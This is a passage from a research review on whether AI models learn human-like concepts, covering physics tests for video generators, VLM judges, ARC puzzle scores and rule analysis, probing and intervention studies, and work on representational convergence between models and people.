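When the prompt described only the starting scene, the overlap averaged 0.194 for where things moved but 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the right time. When Li and colleagues wrote out the whole chain of events in the prompt, the share of questions about the events that a VLM-based judge marked correct rose from about 19% to 33%. The overlap in place and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Telling a generator what will happen therefore helps it show the right events more than the right motion.

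The low overlap makes the problem look worse than it is, because a tiny difference in the first collision can change everything after it. Li and colleagues allowed for some of this by stretching and shifting the generated videos in time, which raised the overlap to 0.104 with the most detailed prompts. But they did not measure how well people, or a simulator given only the first frame, would do, so it is unclear how far 0.104 is from a good result.

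Changing the scene is a better test of whether a model has learned cause and effect, because only the events that depend on the changed object should differ. Li and colleagues removed an object, moved it, resized it or changed its mass, then compared videos from nine models before and after the change. The models rarely made the right changes, and they often altered motion that should have stayed the same. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though the change should have affected what happened.

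Many of the videos failed before they could show a chain of causes, which requires stable objects and first events. In 90 videos the researchers examined closely, 84.4% of the earliest failures were objects or scenes that did not stay consistent, or events that did not happen.

### Do more realistic videos have better physics?

Rädsch and colleagues report that the original Physics-IQ study found visual realism and physical accuracy to be largely unrelated. The models it tested, including the first Sora, Runway and Pika, are now old. They also all did badly at physics, which makes any relationship between the two harder to detect.

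*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 newer generators on 436 tasks, which also cover logic, human behaviour and information such as text and charts. A vision-language model answered questions about each video to test whether the right things happened, and separately rated its overall quality. The five commercial systems scored 32.4 to 39.8 out of 100 on the questions and 50.3 to 59.4 on quality. The six open models scored 14.4 to 17.9 on the questions and 21.3 to 30.5 on quality.

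Models that made better-looking videos generally also got more events right. Part of this relationship is built in, because correct events make up 40% of the quality rating. Among the commercial systems, the quality rating is a poor guide to accuracy. On the tasks about human behaviour, Kling had the highest quality rating (87.2, compared with 76.7 for Sora 2) but scored 32.5 on the questions, compared with 44.7 for Sora 2. The free-fall videos were also all visually consistent, but almost all had poor physics. Video generators seem to be improving in both realism and physics, but the realism of a particular video is weak evidence that its physics is right.

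### Can VLMs judge physics?

Researchers often use VLMs to score generated videos, although VLMs have trouble even counting legs. Wu and colleagues warn that a VLM that judges a video in one pass tends to reward videos that look plausible and to miss errors in the process they show. In another study, which Gao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of questions about physics.

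Gao and colleagues measured the effect by having people rate 320 of their videos. They then checked whether each automatic method ranked pairs of videos of the same task as the people did. Their physical measurements agreed with the human ranking on 51.6% of the pairs, and a VLM that scored the videos directly agreed on 43.4%. The people agreed with one another on only 56.6%, about 13 percentage points more than the VLM agreed with them. The VLM was a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and was given only 24 frames per video, so a stronger model given more frames might do better.

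The choice of method can also change which model scores best. Among the nine models Li and colleagues tested, Cosmos3-Nano did best on the VLM-based questions, while a version of Wan2.2 had the highest overlap in motion. The two methods measure different things, and a reader who saw only the first result would disagree with a reader who saw only the second about which model understands cause.

Large differences are more reliable than small ones. A version of Seedance ranked first among video generators in WorldReasonBench, which uses VLMs, in Gao and colleagues' measurements, and in *Apple-π*, which combines the two approaches. For smaller differences, rule-based scoring is safer where a task allows it. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* uses fixed rules for each puzzle, and its ranking of nine models had a correlation above 0.9 with people's preferences.

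### Zero-shot abilities

There is also some evidence that video generators learn physical laws. *Can World Simulators Reason?*, a 2025 benchmark paper, states that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity, conserves momentum and deforms the ball realistically. This is an example rather than a measurement, and a generator could have learned this kind of scene from similar clips.

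*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case. The researchers prompted Veo 3 with a wide range of visual tasks, without training it on any of them. To show how fast such models were improving, they compared it with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Three of the researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ, which supports a more sceptical view.

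One would expect a model with reusable abstractions to succeed on many unrelated tasks, as Veo does. But a language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo's video generator, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks. They treat the two as a single system, which is reasonable for deciding what Veo can do but doesn't show what the video generator itself has learned.

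### Prediction without pixels

Other optimists think that predicting video teaches a model physics, as long as it doesn't have to predict every pixel. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed V-JEPA, which turns a video into an internal representation and learns to predict the representation of missing parts. Like an abstraction, this representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves, and keep what affects what happens next.

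*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. The model processes two videos, one of which breaks a physical law, for example by showing an object vanish. The researchers measure how far the model's predictions are from what follows in each video, and treat the video with the larger error as the one the model classifies as implausible.

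Without training for the task, V-JEPA picked the physically impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A small version with 115 million parameters and another trained on only one week of video also did better than chance. But on a second benchmark, InfLevel, V-JEPA was right only 62% of the time.

This task is easier than generating a video. To detect that a ball has vanished, a model only has to predict that a ball will be there, whereas a generator has to draw the ball at a specific position in every frame. V-JEPA's results therefore support the claim that a model can learn something about persistent objects from video, but they don't show that the model has learned a law precise enough to pass the free-fall test.

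A generator may still benefit from what such a model learns. Rädsch and colleagues report that the highest score on the original Physics-IQ, 62.6, came from a method by Jianhao Yuan and co-workers that uses such a model to guide a video generator during generation. The best of the six unaided models scored 35.4 in the original evaluation, though those models received only one frame and some methods use several.

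## Do models solve abstract puzzles with the concepts people use?

A model that watches a ball fall or counts an animal's legs has to see what is there, set aside what is usual and apply the right concept. Abstract puzzles remove the second difficulty, because coloured squares on a grid have no usual arrangement. The best-known examples are the grid puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Models now solve nearly all the original puzzles, but several rules can produce the same grid, so a correct answer doesn't show which concepts a model used.

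### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30×30 cells, each in one of ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

In one puzzle, every connected group of fewer than three tiles of the same colour turns green, and larger groups keep their colour. Someone who finds this rule has treated touching tiles as one object and counted the tiles in it. The rule works for groups of any shape, in any position.

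People see the grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary labels, so it shouldn't matter whether red is 2 or 7.

### Scores on the three versions of ARC

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, has released three versions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 contain puzzles like the one above. ARC-AGI-3 contains small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the goal and what each control does by trial and error. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which has entries up to 20 November 2026, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember.

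| Test | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2 and several others | ARC Prize's usual testing program | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize's usual testing program | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6's 99.95% in the *Results* table matches its Provider Adapter score, so the other scores near 100% probably come from that harness too.

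The large difference between the two harnesses suggests that GPT-6 Astra lost most of its points in the Standard harness because it didn't retain what it had worked out. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes an earlier model's score of 7.8% to the same problem, since its harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

The best models now do much better than the average person. People average 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 60% on ARC-AGI-2. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

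None of this is good evidence about vision, because ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as text. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the games also return each frame as text.

### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles, to look for the concepts behind models' answers. It has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked three models from 2025 to state a rule in words along with each answer grid. For comparison, they used unpublished records from an earlier study in which people saw the tasks as pictures, drew their answers in an editor and wrote down their rules.

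The table shows how many grids were correct on the first attempt. In some conditions, the models could write and run Python programs.

| Solver | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | n/a | n/a | 73.0% | n/a |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people. Claude scored only 60.2%, partly because it often wrote the right grid in the wrong format. Accepting those answers raises its score to 72.5%, about the human level.

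Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- *Correct and intended*: the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- *Correct but unintended*: the rule fits the examples by way of some other pattern.
- *Incorrect*: the rule does not fit the examples.

The next table covers only correct grids, with text and Python for the models.

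| Solver | Correct and intended | Correct but unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Many people gave no rule or an unclear one. Of their rules that could be classified, 91.1% were intended, 3.9% unintended and 5.0% incorrect. People stated incorrect rules nearly as often as o3 did, but o3 stated unintended rules about five times as often as people did.

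### Right answers for the wrong reason

In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes from a column. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example by coincidence, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Changing the shapes' colours could change which ones it removes, even though the top and bottom shapes would be the same.

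Other unintended rules gave the right answer. One task requires the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule correctly gives 5 for a row with the colours 3, 5, 8, but it also gives 5 for the row 5, 3, 8, where the middle colour is 3.

Unintended rules were most common in tasks about overlapping shapes, where the solver must work out which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. With text, 70.59% of the models' rules that fitted the examples in these tasks were unintended. Claude, for instance, picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A covered shape often looks sparse because the shapes on top hide some of its cells. But this rule requires no concept of depth, and it would fail if the top shape were full of holes.

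The models' rules also contained fewer words for objects, such as "shape" or "square", and more words for the grid, such as "row", "cell" and "value". This is weaker evidence, because people saw shapes while the models were given rows of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use similar shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. But when the models were given images instead, unintended rules still made up 27% of the rules that fitted the examples, averaged over the 16 concepts, compared with 30% for text. So the digits can't fully explain the unintended rules, unless the models' programs turned the images back into digits.

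### The same puzzles as pictures

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' abstract reasoning on text puzzles and understates it on image puzzles. The figures below show this by counting how often the models gave the intended rule across all 480 tasks, including those where they got the grid wrong. The image figures are from the paper, and the text figures follow from its tables. All are for models that could use Python.

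| Model and input | Correct grid | Correct and intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. The most common obstacles were visual errors, in which the models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. These errors affected 49.1% of o3's answers, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 by letting it measure the picture with image-processing programs, but more reasoning without Python made almost no difference.

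The output format adds to the problem, because people coloured cells in an editor while the models had to write out every cell as a digit. A model that infers the right rule but miscounts a grid's columns, for example as 14 instead of 15, gets no credit.

With text, the conclusion holds clearly for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude. Claude found the intended rule as often as o3, although its accuracy was about 20 points lower. Comparing only their accuracies would wrongly suggest that o3 was much better at finding the intended concepts.

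A similar total for people is harder to calculate, because the earlier study did not keep the rules people gave when their grids were wrong. If the unclassified rules were like the classified ones, people gave both a correct grid and an intended rule in about 67% of cases. The total must be higher than that, because some people will have understood the rule but drawn the grid wrong. So the gap between people and o3 is probably at least ten points, which is larger than the difference in their accuracy suggests, but not enormous.

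### Mistakes that many people share

People also find rules that the designers did not intend. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people CogARC, a set of 75 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and recorded every change they made to the grid. With up to three attempts per puzzle, 40 people supervised by video call solved 89.5% on average, and 220 people working online solved 80.1%. The online average leaves out anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

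People's errors were far from random. On many puzzles, five or more people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt. In one puzzle, the solver had to add a red segment to complete a rotating pattern. Fifty-four people got it right, but three wrong grids together were more common than the right one.

The puzzle about small groups turning green also had two common wrong answers. Most people who gave one of these answers drew it as directly as others drew the right grid, with few extra steps. They had apparently settled on a different rule and applied it without hesitation. Ahn and colleagues suggest that such errors come from inductive biases, the tendencies that let people generalise from a few examples but occasionally mislead them.

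This weakens any inference from a wrong grid alone. People who made these errors certainly have the concepts of object and number, so a model that makes the same errors may have those concepts too. It also affects the comparison in ConceptARC, because people's unintended rules would often have led to wrong grids, and the earlier study did not keep the rules for those. Such rules can be common among errors, since 52.1% of o3's wrong text grids came with an unintended rule that fitted all the examples.

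People and models seem to find different puzzles hard. In CogARC, puzzles with more complex rules were harder for people (a correlation of 0.61), while grid size and the number of changes required made no measurable difference. In ConceptARC, the models had particular trouble with large, detailed outputs. On tasks where stray cells must be removed from a pattern, o3 scored 46.7% with text and people scored 89%. On counting tasks, which usually have small outputs, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. A solver can know which cells to remove and still make a mistake copying the rest, and the people in CogARC could copy the whole input grid with one click.

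### Can a stated rule show how a model solved the puzzle?

The rule a model describes might not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of cases for every model, with both text and images, so few of the descriptions were unrelated to the answers. But a model could still work out the grid by some other process and then write a rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain a hunch.

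The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of tasks. A single odd rule, such as Gemini's sorting by colour number, therefore doesn't show how the model always treats that puzzle. The overall percentages stayed stable, so they fairly describe how often a model states an intended rule. Across four text settings, o3 gave an intended rule at least once for 85.8% of the tasks, far more than in any one setting.

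Whether a rule counts as intended is a matter of judgement. Four raters who classified the same 192 rules agreed on 84.8% of them on average (κ = 0.70), which is good agreement but leaves room for dispute. In one task, for example, the solver has to remove magenta cells that lie outside a shape. Gemini removed every magenta cell next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as an unintended rule because it replaces containment with connections between neighbouring cells. Yet being able to reach the edge is close to what "outside" means. The rule is less general than the human one, because it would leave the centre of a solid magenta block untouched, but it is much closer to the concept than sorting by colour number.

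A stronger test is to change the puzzle in a way that should not matter and see whether the answers change. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, a newer model than the three in their main study, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which have no obvious numerical order. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

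The drop shows that GPT-5.2 relied on something specific to the digits, but not necessarily on rules like Gemini's. The public puzzles have been available for years, and a model may recognise a familiar puzzle more easily in its usual form. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when they were written with symbols, so shortcuts that use the order of the digits can't explain most of its success.

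The games in ARC-AGI-3 offer some evidence about more recent models. An unintended rule can fit three fixed examples by luck, but in a game every action tests the player's idea of how things work, and later levels test it again in new situations. GPT-6 Astra's notes from these games record objects, their positions and what each control does. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's location, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. These are much closer to the variables a person would track than the parity or order of colour codes. But ARC Prize selected the examples to illustrate the model's style of note-taking, so they don't show how often its notes use the concepts people use.

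## Is the abstraction missing, or present and unused?

A model can have the right concept and still give a wrong answer. On ConceptARC, models given the puzzles as pictures often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. To tell whether a concept is missing or present but unused, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity and test what happens when they change it.

### Three views of the same errors

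Some researchers think that models learn only surface statistics, meaning which pixels, shapes and words tend to occur together. On this view, a generator can produce a convincing street without any variable for how far away a car is. Marcus offers one version of this view, claiming that current systems fit neighbouring parts together without an overall understanding of the world. If this view is right, no change to the prompt or to the network's activity should make the model use the missing concept.

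Others think models have human-like abstractions that their outputs do not always express. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to image generators. They compare a generator to a bilingual person who usually speaks one language and shows that they know the other only when they have a reason to use it.

Models may also have real abstractions that differ from ours. A variable inside a network can keep what matters for the training task and discard the rest, as an abstraction should, yet group things in a way no person would. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued, for example, that classifiers rely on predictive features that people don't notice.

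The same view need not hold for every concept. A generator could have a human-like variable for depth and none for number.

### Probing, and why a readable variable may be unused

The classifiers that detected a fifth leg from LLaVA-OneVision's internal activity are probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a larger network's activity without changing that network.

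The probe has to be simple. The pixels already contain the number of legs, so a powerful enough probe could count them itself, and its success would show nothing about the network. Researchers often use a linear probe, which only multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Even a linear probe can find chance patterns among thousands of numbers, so careful researchers also train one on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy.

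A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, still answered "four". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a probe can read several different descriptions of the same scene, its success doesn't show which one the network relies on. Researchers can find out with an intervention, in which they change the network's activity until the probe's reading changes, then check whether the output changes to match.

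### Depth inside an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used both methods on the first version of Stable Diffusion, which had learned to make pictures without any depth data. They looked for representations of which pixels belong to the main object and how far each part of the scene is from the viewer. They used two other networks to label 617 generated pictures with these properties, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from Stable Diffusion's attention layers at each of 15 denoising steps.

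The score for the main object is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and labelled regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step, while the best probe of a network with random weights scored 0.30. For depth, the probes' average error was 0.47, while the lowest error for the random network was 0.95.

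Both variables appeared early. A probe could outline the main object at the second step and read the layout of a hotel room at the fifth, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. The network that had supplied the object labels detected nothing in these noisy pictures. The compressed picture that Stable Diffusion works on did not simply contain this information, since a probe of the component that does the compressing scored 0.15 for the main object at the fifth step, compared with 0.84 for Stable Diffusion's own layers.

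To test whether the generator uses these variables, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They adjusted the activity in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the generator finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The object tended to move to its new place, with a median overlap with the shifted outline of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. A similar edit to depth reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63.

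This is good evidence that the generator has learned more than surface statistics, at least for depth and for the difference between an object and its background. However, Chen and colleagues had discarded about 10% of the pictures as visibly corrupted, so the results provide little evidence about what happens inside the network when a picture goes wrong. Representing where the main object is also doesn't require representing how many parts it has, so a generator could represent the outline of a hand and still draw it with six fingers.

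### Concepts that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The models received the colour and size as numbers instead of words. At many points during training, the researchers asked for small blue circles in three ways: with the ordinary input, with an input that specified a stronger blue, and by adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal activity.

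With the ordinary input, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others still failed. With either the exaggerated input or the added component, every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps. None of the methods worked before then, so neither the exaggerated input nor the added component created the ability by itself.

The researchers then took the input-processing part of a finished model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this part, versions from about the same point in training onward could produce small blue circles from the ordinary input. The models had therefore learned to combine the two concepts before they learned to connect that ability to the input.

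The same gap appeared with photographs of faces. A model trained without photographs of women in hats still did not produce them from the ordinary input after two million training steps. Editing its internal activity made it produce them from about 500,000 steps onward.

Some concepts are more likely to stay hidden than others. Park and colleagues define the concept signal as

σ_i = |∂G(z) / ∂z_i|

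where G(z) is the picture that results from a list of concepts *z*, and z_i is one of them. It measures how much the picture changes when one concept changes. Models learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more strongly, and size faster when large and small differed more. An extra finger changes few pixels, so on this account generators should be slow to learn the number of fingers.

Incomplete captions also slow learning. As the researchers removed the word "red" from more descriptions of red triangles, the model drew purple triangles, and eventually red ones, when asked for blue. With half the descriptions incomplete, the model reached full accuracy on an exaggerated input after about 1,000 steps, but on the ordinary input it still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Captions seldom mention that a strawberry is red, which may be why a large image generator drew a red strawberry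 when asked for a yellow one.

These experiments show that a failed prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept. But a small blue circle only combines a familiar colour with a familiar size, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often relational or built from other concepts.

The evidence for hidden abilities in large generators is weaker. When Lei and colleagues replaced familiar names with descriptions, the diffusion model FLUX.2-dev improved by 0.09 but still made most of its errors. Janus-Pro-7B, a unified model that both interprets and generates pictures, hardly improved. Lei and colleagues conclude that the usual associations are tied to particular words in diffusion models but persist in unified models however the prompt is worded.

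### Shadows and vanishing points

If a generator has an accurate model of three-dimensional space, its pictures should obey the geometry of perspective. Lines that are parallel in a scene, such as the edges of a corridor, must converge on one vanishing point in the picture, and shadows must fit the position of the light. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated pictures differ from photographs in these ways.

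The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier to tell generated pictures from photographs. For their hardest tests, they kept only the pictures it misclassified or could not classify with confidence, so that faint traces in the pixels could not reveal which were generated. They then gave three new classifiers only geometric information. The first used the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second used line segments, and the third used a map of how each part of the picture relates to the horizon and vanishing points.

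The score was the probability that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. On indoor scenes where the ordinary classifier scored 0.51, the one that used line segments scored 0.82. On similarly difficult outdoor scenes, the one that used perspective maps scored 0.84. The classifiers learned from pictures by the generator Kandinsky but also worked on pictures by DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and SDXL. They worked on pictures by DeepFloyd only after the researchers retrained them.

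Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators cannot reliably reproduce the geometry of real scenes. They suggest that correct perspective requires close coordination between distant parts of a picture. The work on locality also found this coordination to be weak.

However, a difference from photographs isn't always a mistake. A generator that draws fewer window frames than real rooms have would produce unusual lines even with perfect perspective. Maps of the regions that the classifiers relied on did highlight real mistakes, such as two chairs with shadows from different light sources, but these examples don't show how common such mistakes are. The generators date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

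The result is compatible with the depth information that Chen and colleagues found. A rough depth map is enough to place a bed in front of a wall, but it doesn't determine where the lines of the ceiling should meet. As with the bicycles, a faulty drawing is only weak evidence that the concept is missing.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues test for an abstraction by looking at what a network learns next. A network that already has a variable should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on it. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, has three steps:

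1. Create many small training sets in which the answer depends only on the proposed variable.
2. Train a fresh copy of the network on each.
3. Check whether the copies treat inputs alike when the variable has the same value, and differently when it does not.

A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999, but it extrapolated poorly on new tasks that depended on masses, relative positions and velocities. It was also trained to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m1 × m2 / d², where m1 and m2 are the masses and *d* is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas then found a different law in each of five samples of the transformer's predictions. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. The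 program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

When researchers trained an Othello network to reconstruct the game board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had apparently learned an abstraction that kept only what it needed to predict a legal move, which is different from the board a player sees.

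The failure with gravity may come from how the network's data was encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing in the encoding to show that neighbouring symbols were close together in space. Linear probes could recover the coordinates only roughly (r² of about 0.86). Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

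Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, so that small errors did not build up. A network with access to a long history fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. When the researchers restricted its attention to the immediate past, it formed variables for gravitational force, as in Newton's account. Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

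r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × a(r(t))

Here, *r* is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations, and *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes at that position.

An ellipse is a real abstraction that predicts orbits well, but it doesn't give the force on a planet. Accurate predictions therefore don't show which abstraction a network has learned. A small change in design can determine which one it learns. The networks in these experiments processed coordinates rather than video, so the results don't show what video generators have learned about gravity.

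### The same skull from two networks

A concept may also exist only in pieces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw skulls that look identical. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so it can draw only one picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second in the usual way to copy the first one's picture.

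Because the only input is a position, the researchers could display every unit's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained network it distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

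Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle different cases of one concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. When they asked GPT-4o for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, it drew the hand correctly every time, but it failed in all three pictures they show from their request for an ape with an extra thumb.

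Fracture would also explain why GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chess and xiangqi boards far more accurately than the legs of altered animals. The model might have several ways of counting, each of which works on certain kinds of picture. If so, there is no single answer to whether the concept is missing or unused, because the model can count some things and not others.

The evidence for fracture in large models is weak. GPT-4o might have seen many human hands with extra digits and few ape hands, and a few pictures cannot show how often it fails. The skull network was trained on a single picture, which gave it little basis for learning that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would produce a unified representation. They also note that GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks, whereas GPT-4 could do both.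 GPT-4 may have one general way of adding, or it may have enough separate ones to hide the problem.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives some evidence against widespread fracture. It reports that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly represent a picture as a sum of separate components, one for each concept. The components are nearly at right angles, so changing one barely affects the others. Models with more of this structure handled new combinations of concepts better.

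*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers tend to represent independent variables separately, which takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In one of its tests, a separate representation needs 10 dimensions and a joint one needs 242. These numbers match five variables with three values each, since 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 and 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

### Do different models converge on the same concepts?

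If all good models end up with the same concepts, and people share them, then a concept that seems to be missing is more likely to be present and unused. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this is supposed to happen even when the models differ in architecture and training data, or when one processes images and another text.

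The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of learner will find short summaries of the details that affect things far away, and that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. Most details of a thing have no such effect. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, matter far more to its surroundings than the position of each molecule. If the hypothesis is right, a capable network should contain something close to our concept of a person, which would make it easier to give instructions in human terms.

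Most of the evidence concerns how similar models are to each other. Researchers measure this in two main ways. For neighbour overlap, they list each item's nearest neighbours in two models and count how many appear on both lists. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the items.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling which items were matched, to measure the scores that arise by chance. After the correction, most of the global convergence between models disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

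Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the global convergence, because it used the highest score across many layers. They consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

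Even if models' representations do converge, that would not show that the models have the right concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that models may agree because they learned the same spurious correlations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

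### Comparing models with people

Other studies compare models directly with people, usually by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For people and for each model, they found 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices, such as how animal-related an object is or how fine its pattern is. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and closely matched people's.

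*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that vision networks relied mainly on how objects look, while people relied mainly on what the objects are. Many of the networks' dimensions that seemed human-like at first responded less consistently to a single property than a human dimension would.

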